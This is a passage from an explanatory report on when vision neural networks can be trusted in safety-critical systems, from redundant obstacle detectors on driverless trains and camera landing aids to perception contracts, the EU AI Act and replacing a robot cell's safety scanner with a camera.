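| Design | One dangerous miss in, if errors are independent | One dangerous miss in, if 5% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| One module (two channels) | 7,500 hours | 3,500 hours |
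| Two modules | 4.7 million hours | 6,000 hours |
| Three modules | 2.9 billion hours | 6,000 hours |
| Required | 10 million hours | 10 million hours |

Using figures that assume misses are independent, Peleska and colleagues conclude that one module is not enough, but that three make a slow freight train certifiable with cameras alone. If all six channels shared 5% of misses, the same train would exceed the limit by a factor of about 1,700. To meet the limit, they could share no more than about one miss in 33,000. Confirming this by testing would take about 100,000 misses by one channel, none of them shared by all of the other five. At a miss rate of 4%, that requires 2.5 million obstacles, as many as testing the whole system directly would take.

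The team proposes an easier test of independence. For each image, software finds the pixels that determined each channel's answer, and a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. One channel might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. Unrelated pixels are useful evidence that the channels use different methods, but they don't show that the channels fail independently, because the same shadow can hide both the wheels and the grille. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) also warn that duplicated computation remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components.

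Fog, snow and sand can blind all the cameras at once. Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel in a module to detect this and trigger an emergency stop. That seems reasonable for dense fog, which leaves no shapes in the picture, but less so for thin mist that hides only a distant person.

The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. A broken cable in one channel doesn't make a break in the next much more likely, but two networks trained on similar images may miss the same obstacles. The team therefore proposes certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products. This standard allows for errors left by imperfect training but sets no numerical limits.

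Requiring all three modules to agree also causes needless stops. If each of the six channels processes ten images a second and raises one isolated false alarm per million images, the train makes a needless stop about every five hours. Using a majority vote of the three modules would prevent many of these stops. But the train would then miss an obstacle whenever two modules missed it, which at the assumed error rates would happen about six times as often as the limit allows.

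### Ten frames are not ten chances

Peleska and colleagues calculate the risk for a single processing cycle, although their example system runs ten cycles a second. The detector therefore has many chances to spot a fallen tree as the train approaches, but if it misses the tree in one cycle, it is more likely to miss it in the next, as with the pedestrian in a dark coat.

Suppose that a detector misses one frame in 1,000 and that after a miss, it has a 95% chance of missing the next frame too. The chance of missing all ten frames in a given second is then

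0.001 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.00063,

or one in 1,600, compared with 10⁻³⁰ if the frames were independent. Over five seconds it falls to about one in 12,000, so waiting does help if the view changes. It helps much less if the cause stays the same, as with a grey object lying on grey stones.

Correlation also makes test results look stronger than they are. Ten minutes of video at ten frames a second contain 6,000 images. If none shows a miss, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below one in 2,000 if the images were independent. But if misses come in runs of 20 frames on average, as they do in this example, the video is equivalent to only about 300 independent images, and the bound rises to one in 100. Developers should therefore count separate encounters with obstacles, as Waymo would have to count separate school buses.

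### Landing by camera

Airliners have landed automatically for decades by following radio beams from transmitters on the ground. A camera-based landing aid finds the runway in an image and calculates the aircraft's position from it, so it can work at airfields without those transmitters. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied such an aid with Daedalean, a start-up in Zurich, in a joint project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks. A follow-up project studied a camera system for spotting other aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*.

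Design assurance means showing that developers followed a process strict enough to keep dangerous mistakes out of the product. For ordinary aviation software, engineers break requirements into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of code, then test the pieces and the whole. Diagrams show this process as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. The process doesn't suit a neural network, because no engineer can trace a requirement such as "find the runway" to particular parameters.

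EASA and Daedalean's answer is learning assurance, which adds a second V for the data and the training, so the diagram becomes a W. Developers write requirements for the images, check that the collection meets them, train the network and test it on separate images. They test it again on the aircraft's computer, where the converted network may behave slightly differently. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reports that the two projects examined every step. A later appendix to EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) considers whether the graphics processors that run such networks can meet existing rules for aircraft electronics.

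The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tried the W-shaped process on Daedalean's landing aid to see whether the process could satisfy the intent of American certification (Future Transport News, *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*). According to Daedalean, the project included flight tests and assessed the aid as a backup for other navigation systems.

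A network can be much less reliable if it serves only as a backup. If the main system fails on one landing in 100,000 and the camera aid on one in 1,000, both fail on one in 100 million, provided the failures are unrelated. Satellite navigation and a camera fail for mostly different reasons. But the camera works best in clear weather, when a pilot can see the runway too, so it helps little if satellite navigation fails in fog.

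Developers need test results as well as a careful process, and the tests depend on a written description of the conditions in which the aid will work. For a landing aid, the description might list distance, approach angle, light, visibility and runway surface. Dividing each of these into four bands gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1% in every combination takes about 300 independent approaches per combination, or about 307,000 in total. With two bands for each condition, there are 32 combinations and the total falls to about 9,600 approaches.

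EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its AI component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that developers had no further guidance on defining either, and proposes a method.

### EASA's proposals in 2026

EASA's general rules for AI were still proposals in 2026. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September 2026 it was still moving toward such requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

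That month, EASA (2026) presented *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* to Asian and Pacific regulators. The paper says developers should show that a system works safely within its declared operational domain, including in abnormal and borderline conditions, and keep monitoring it in use. It also says the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so a network that is hard to verify is not held to a lower standard.

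The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. At Level 1, AI assists a person, as a landing aid assists a pilot. At Level 2, it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it may act with little or no human intervention. EASA first explored Level 3 in draft guidance in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The agency writes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, which fits the Uber crash and the tests of radiologists.

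### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification aims to prove a statement about every input in a given set, where a test checks only some of them. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, which represent two pixels that may vary a little. It calculates

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.65)

and reports an obstacle if a − b is positive. A quick method tracks the range of each number. Here a lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and b between 0 and 0.25, so a − b might be as low as −0.15, and the method proves nothing.

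An exact method treats the two possibilities for b separately. If b is zero, a − b is at least 0.1. If b is positive, a − b equals 0.65 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.05. The network therefore reports an obstacle for all of the infinitely many allowed pairs of values.

Each unit that can switch between zero and a positive value, as b can, doubles the number of cases, so thirty such units give more than a billion. Verification programs can rule out many cases at once, but Bansal and colleagues write that these techniques still don't scale to the large networks in modern autonomous vehicles.

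The other problem, which faster computers wouldn't solve, is stating what the network should do. Nobody can write a formula for all images of a person on a railway track, but engineers can write one for all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. They can then prove that the network's answer stays the same for those images. As with randomised smoothing, the proof doesn't cover other photographs.

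### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how wrong the perception system may be while the controller still keeps the vehicle safe, without describing images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Let M(x) be the set of estimates the contract allows when the true state is x.

- **Conformance:** in every safe state x and every condition in the domain, the system's estimate lies in M(x).
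- **Correctness:** from every safe state x, any estimate in M(x) leads the controller to another safe state.

Suppose an aircraft has to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. Every second, the controller removes half of the offset that the camera software reports, and wind can push the aircraft up to 3 metres sideways. If the true offset is x and the software's error is e, the next offset is at most

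|x|/2 + |e|/2 + 3.

At the edge of the safe area, where |x| = 10, this is 8 + |e|/2. The contract is therefore that the error never exceeds 4 metres, which keeps the aircraft within 10 metres. The algebra proves this for every position and every permitted gust if the model meets the contract, but whether the model does so has to be tested. If 3,000 independent images produced no error above 4 metres, developers would know only that larger errors occur in fewer than about one image in 1,000.

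Researchers have used perception contracts to analyse lane keeping and the automated landing of a drone. Miao and colleagues used one while a car was driving. Their software works out which true states could have produced each perception estimate, then acts as if the most dangerous one is real. In simulations of a car following another in various weather, it prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made trips only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 may have happened because the contract, learned from data, didn't cover all the errors.

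A contract can also fail when the surroundings change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore add a second probability to the guarantee. For example, they might find a 90% chance that the new surroundings still fit their model and, if the surroundings do fit, that at least 99% of runs will be safe. Reporting both probabilities is more honest than giving a single figure, but they have tested the method only on a synthetic task and a simple simulated car.

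Bansal and colleagues leave the network unverified and add a simpler detector that engineers can verify. This detector uses lidar and is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance d whose height is at least kd + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and c were 0.2 metres, it would detect every obstacle 1 metre high from 80 metres away. A train that brakes at 0.7 m/s² could stop within that distance from speeds up to about 38 km/h, ignoring reaction time. At 120 km/h, the guaranteed detection would come about 700 metres too late. The proof covers only whether an obstacle exists, and it assumes that the lidar works as specified.

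### Fenced tracks and open tracks

These guarantees hold only inside a specified domain, and one could object that accidents happen outside it. A proof that covers only clear days doesn't show that a train is safe in fog, and a list of known obstacles leaves out those nobody thought of. The usual reply is that nobody can prove anything about an unlimited world, and that a narrow domain makes both proof and testing feasible.

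The driverless trains already in service support this reply. Peleska and colleagues (2023) note that a driverless metro line has run in Paris since 1998. Such metros keep people off the track with barriers and platform doors, so they don't need a classifier to recognise obstacles. At the time of that paper, no driverless system had full certification for open track, where people and animals can get in. The mining company Rio Tinto gained accreditation for autonomous trains in 2018, according to a report cited in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026), but the accreditation doesn't show that the trains depend on a vision model. In aviation, EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI assistance for aircrew as something developers are exploring and names no approved landing aid.

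Like the motorway system that has to check for fog, a vehicle approved for a narrow domain needs a way to detect when it is leaving that domain. Peleska and colleagues argue that a train can't leave its domain because signalling sends it only along permitted tracks. This is convincing for location, but signalling can't prevent the train from meeting mist or an unfamiliar object. The vehicle also needs a safe way to respond when it leaves the domain. A train can usually stop, while an aircraft close to the ground has to climb away and needs a pilot or another navigation system to guide it. Developers should therefore define the domain by conditions that independent instruments can measure, and count any condition that only the network can judge as a risk outside the guarantee.

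## What the cases have in common and how to judge a new task

The nine cases differ in several features that a practitioner can check before relying on a model. The table compares the cases on these features, starting with the X-ray models that researchers retested at new hospitals.

| Case | Control over inputs | Who gains by deceiving it | Categories complete | Detects its own failures | Time for fallback | Miss; false alarm | Evidence before use |
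|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays at new hospitals | Scanners and patients vary | Hardly anyone | No, one disease | No | Hours, if a doctor also reads | Untreated illness; more tests | Tests at the training hospitals |
| Traffic signs | Open road | Vandals, saboteurs | Nearly | Rarely | Seconds | Ignored stop sign; needless braking | Little is public |
| Uber | Open road, night | Hardly anyone | No | No | A few seconds | Death; hard braking | Test drives |
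| Tesla | Open road, any weather | Hardly anyone | No | Often too late | Seconds at most | Crash; sudden slowdown | Company tests, mostly unpublished |
| Waymo | Parts of certain cities | Pranksters | No | Sometimes asks a person | None at speed, minutes when stopped | Crash; delay | Company tests, crash record later |
| Retinal screening | Clinic can retake the photograph | Hardly anyone | No, one disease | Rejects poor photographs | Days or weeks | Late treatment; needless visit | Trial in ordinary clinics |
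| Breast screening | Standard machines | Hardly anyone | No, one disease | No, but a radiologist reads too | Days | Late diagnosis; needless recall | Randomised trial |
| Gun detection | Fixed cameras, any scene | An attacker who hides the gun | No | No, but people review alerts | A minute or two | Deaths; armed police | Little independent evidence |
| Trains and aircraft | Known routes, changing weather | Saboteurs | No for obstacles | Partly | Train can stop, aircraft must climb | Collision; needless stop | Calculations, some flight tests |

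Relying on the software was best justified in retinal screening and in breast screening with a radiologist. In both, the clinic takes the picture and a doctor has days to correct an error. Researchers also tested the software with the staff who would use it. The drivers of Uber's and Tesla's cars had seconds at most to correct an error, and the evidence came mainly from the companies' own driving.

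Almost every list of categories leaves something out, in the good cases as well as the bad ones, so what happens to things not on the list matters more than how long the list is. Retinal software doesn't check for glaucoma, but a patient can still see an eye doctor about it. Uber's software, by contrast, used the wrong category to predict where a person would walk.

Three cases fit the pattern badly. Waymo's cars drive on open roads and often have no time for a fallback, yet they crash far less often than people do. The X-ray models look much like retinal screening in most columns, but they could use a shortcut that only a test at another hospital was likely to reveal. At Kenwood High School, the reviewers canceled the gun alert in time, but the principal's call still brought armed police.

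Nine cases can't show which feature matters most. Even if each of the seven features had only two possible values, there would be 128 combinations, and several of these cases are well known because they went wrong. The comparison is more useful for finding questions to ask about a new task than for scoring it.

### Six questions in order

1. How often may the system cause harm, and what rates of misses and false alarms does that allow? If nobody can say, do not use the model.
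2. Can anyone gain by deceiving it? If so, use its accuracy under attack to answer the remaining questions.
3. Has anyone measured the complete system on unselected cases from the place of use? If not, do not use it yet. Run it silently, with nobody acting on its answers, until it has processed enough cases.
4. Is the upper bound on each error rate within the limit, in every condition and for every group of people that matters? If so, use it alone and keep measuring.
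5. If not, can something else catch the errors in time, and do the two together stay within the limit? If so, use it with that fallback.
6. If not, do the people who would otherwise do the task decide better with the model than without it? If so, use it only as advice. If not, do not use it.

The answer can differ between two uses of the same model. It might be acceptable for a gun alert to lock a school's doors without review, but not to summon armed police without it. It is therefore better to list the actions each output will trigger and go through the questions for each action.

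A person counts as a fallback under question 5 only if someone has measured how many of the model's errors that person catches. According to the National Academies, human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and as one person supervises more robots. A supervisor who catches most of one machine's errors may therefore miss many when watching ten.

A model's advice also needs testing, because it can make people worse at finding what the model missed, as it did with British mammogram readers. The model's own accuracy doesn't measure this effect, so answering question 6 requires comparing how well people perform with and without the model.

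### When a test turns up failures

Narrowing the operating domain helps when failures cluster in a condition that something other than the model can detect. Suppose a model misses 10 obstacles in 1,000 tests, and 8 of the misses come from the 400 tests at night. Its daytime miss rate is 2 in 600, or 0.33%, compared with 1% overall. But with only two failures, the 95% upper bound on the daytime rate is 6.3/600, or about 1%. The developers also chose to separate day from night after seeing the results, and with enough conditions to choose from, one will look good by chance. They need new daytime tests before they rely on the lower figure.

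A second sensor helps when its failures have different causes from the first sensor's. Its average accuracy is a poor guide, because it matters only for the objects the first sensor missed. For example, if a camera misses 40 of 4,000 obstacles and a lidar misses 1% of obstacles overall, independent errors would mean that both miss one obstacle in 10,000. If the lidar misses 2 of the camera's 40, both miss one in 2,000, five times as many.

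Abstention is the right remedy when wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than right ones, or when a separate check can spot bad images. Someone also needs time to handle the cases the model declines. In a car at motorway speed, abstention achieves little unless the car can slow down safely by itself.

If none of these works, the developers should stop. One sign that repairs aren't working is that most new failures are of new kinds. If 15 of 20 recorded failures are the only one of their kind, Good–Turing estimation gives about a 75% chance that the next failure will be of an unrecorded kind, so repairing the known kinds would prevent only about a quarter of future failures.

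### Standards for road vehicles

Car engineers have long followed ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults such as a broken wire or a programming error. A network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no fault in this sense. ISO 21448, published in 2022, therefore covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its sensors or algorithms aren't good enough for the situation. It requires developers to reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

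According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, neither standard mentions neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, gives the most detailed guidance on them and recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. ANSI/UL 4600, which railway researchers proposed for obstacle detectors, requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. A claim such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night" would need support from smaller claims about detection, prediction and braking.

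The paper's hazard analysis examines five limits of neural networks in driving, first as causes of accidents and then as openings for attackers. In the second part, it rates the risk as high for deliberate manipulation and shifted data, and medium for implausible outputs and decisions that engineers can't trace. It rates the risk from answers that reach the planning software late as low and acceptable if the developers monitor the delay.

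The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement and don't rest on incident data. Some are debatable. For example, they rate planting manipulated images in the training data as easy, which is plausible for pictures from the web but less so for a carmaker's own recordings. The analysis also covers only perception from camera images, so it would not have caught the rule that sent Waymo's cars past school buses.

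### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as education and law enforcement, and those that form part of certain regulated products. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the standards companies needed were not ready. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products (Cooley, a law firm, gives the old and new dates side by side).

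Screening software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device falls under the 2028 date. A model on sale before then stays exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to the separate laws for those products. One of these laws, Squire Patton Boggs explains, requires every car model to be approved before it goes on sale.

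The European Commission's *Article 15*, which contains the Act's rules on accuracy and robustness, requires makers of high-risk systems to state the accuracy in the instructions for use and keep performance consistent over the system's life. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples. They may use a backup or fail-safe plan to help make the system robust.

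The article sets no minimum accuracy, which is sensible for a law that covers so many tasks. But a stated accuracy means little unless the buyer knows how the maker chose the test images, as the ImageNet retests showed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

Technical standards could make the rules more precise, and a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management. So for now, a company has to decide for itself how much robustness is "appropriate".

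### Safety cases and outcome statistics

Engineers disagree about whether a company should have to argue that it has dealt with each hazard, or whether a better safety record than human drivers' is enough. Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, thinks companies should have to make the argument. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former NHTSA adviser, supports the same side. In a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, she argued that self-driving cars replace drivers' errors with programmers' errors, and that their AI's failures are hard to predict.

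On the other side, Kalra, who calculated how many test miles a fleet would need, and a RAND colleague argued in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many deaths. Suppose human drivers would cause 10,000 deaths a year on some set of roads. Replacing them all with cars that are only 10% safer would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, so a ten-year delay would result in 10,000 deaths that the cars would have prevented.

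Arguments can also be wrong. The calculation for driverless freight trains, for example, holds only if the cameras very rarely miss the same obstacle. A safety case covers only the hazards someone thought of, and the company that writes it wants a favourable conclusion. In breast screening, nobody could have predicted by argument how radiologists would respond to the software, but a randomised trial measured the result.

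Outcome statistics have a different weakness in that a company usually collects them by exposing people to the risk. They can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose 100 people a year are injured on some roads, 5 of them wheelchair users. If self-driving cars cut the total to 50, 15 of them wheelchair users, the average risk halves but the risk to wheelchair users triples. Koopman considers such transfers one reason a better average isn't enough.

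The kind of evidence a company needs should depend on how rare the harm is. If the acceptable rate for a hazard is lower than the 3/n that a clean record can establish, the company needs an argument backed by tests of that hazard. Waymo's mileage is enough for injury crashes but not for deaths or stopped school buses, so the demand for a safety case is justified for those two.

### A camera that stops a robot

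An industrial robot often works in a cell, an area that people enter only to load parts or fix a fault. Light barriers or laser scanners at its edge stop the robot when anything crosses. They are very reliable, but they also stop the robot for every automated vehicle that delivers parts. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is developing a camera system that distinguishes people from these vehicles and adjusts the robot's speed. Suppose a factory wants to replace its scanner with such a camera.

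The first step is to set a limit on misses. If the factory's risk assessment requires SIL 2, there must be less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If workers enter the cell twice an hour and every miss is dangerous, the camera must miss fewer than one in 2 million entries. A needless stop loses only a little production, so the factory can tolerate far more false alarms than misses.

Hardly anyone gains by deceiving the camera to hurt a colleague. But a worker annoyed by needless stops might cover or turn the camera, so the robot has to stop when the view is blocked.

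Proving the camera's miss rate takes 6 million entries without a miss, or about 340 years in one cell. Nobody can therefore show that the camera is good enough to work alone, so it can't replace the scanner. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* gives guidance for networks that judge the distance between robots and workers. Following such guidance carefully improves the camera but doesn't provide the entries needed to prove its miss rate.

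The next question is what could catch the camera's errors. A colleague with an emergency stop button isn't enough. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, in the text on EUR-Lex, emergency stops may back up other protection but not replace it. The existing scanner can do the job if it stays connected directly to the robot's stop circuit. Engineers place such a device at least

S = K × T + C

from the moving parts, where K is the speed of an approaching person, T the time from detection to standstill, and C an allowance for reach. With a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, 0.6 seconds to stop and 0.85 metres for an outstretched arm, S is about 1.8 metres. The camera could slow the robot when a person is still 4 metres away, which would avoid some full stops. A slower robot stops sooner, so the factory might be tempted to move the scanner's boundary closer. It shouldn't, because the robot will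 be at full speed whenever the camera misses someone.

Letting the robot keep working while a vehicle enters would save more time, but the camera would then have to cancel the scanner's stop, so the scanner would no longer protect against the camera's errors. If the camera mistook one worker in 1,000 for a vehicle, the robot would keep moving with a person in the cell about once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the limit. It would be safer to send the vehicles through an opening too low for a person to walk through.

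The factory could also buy a newer sensor that doesn't need to recognise people. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026) describes a certified device that measures distances with light and slows or stops the robot when anything approaches. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes another certified sensor, which its maker intends as an independent check beneath a camera and its AI. Both descriptions come from the makers, so the factory should check which safety level and conditions each certificate covers.

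The law is also a reason to keep the scanner. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) lists a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. The regulation requires that people be unable to reach moving parts, and that those parts stop if a component in a protective device fails. A dead camera can trigger that stop, but when a working camera misses a kneeling worker, there is no component failure to trigger it.

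A European Parliament summary says that safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an outside assessment. The testing company Intertek (2025), which sells such assessments, thinks this includes most trained models, even if they no longer learn after sale. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the group writing the official guidance had not yet agreed on AI safety functions in October 2026. The EU also has until August 2028 to add its requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation. A camera that only saves production time, and whose failure endangers nobody, would probably not count as a safety component under the amended AI Act.

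The factory should therefore use the camera with the scanner as its fallback. The camera may slow or stop the robot but never start it, speed it up inside the scanner's boundary or cancel a stop. Before letting the camera control the robot, staff should test it on about 300 staged entries with the robot off, including some by people who kneel, carry large boxes or wear dark overalls. If the camera misses none, its miss rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, which is low enough when its purpose is to save time.

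The scanner also records every entry, so the factory can count how many the camera misses. If 1,000 similar cells shared their records, they would collect 6 million entries in about four months of continuous work. Those records would be a reason to reconsider using the camera alone if the software had stayed the same and the camera had missed nobody in any type of cell.
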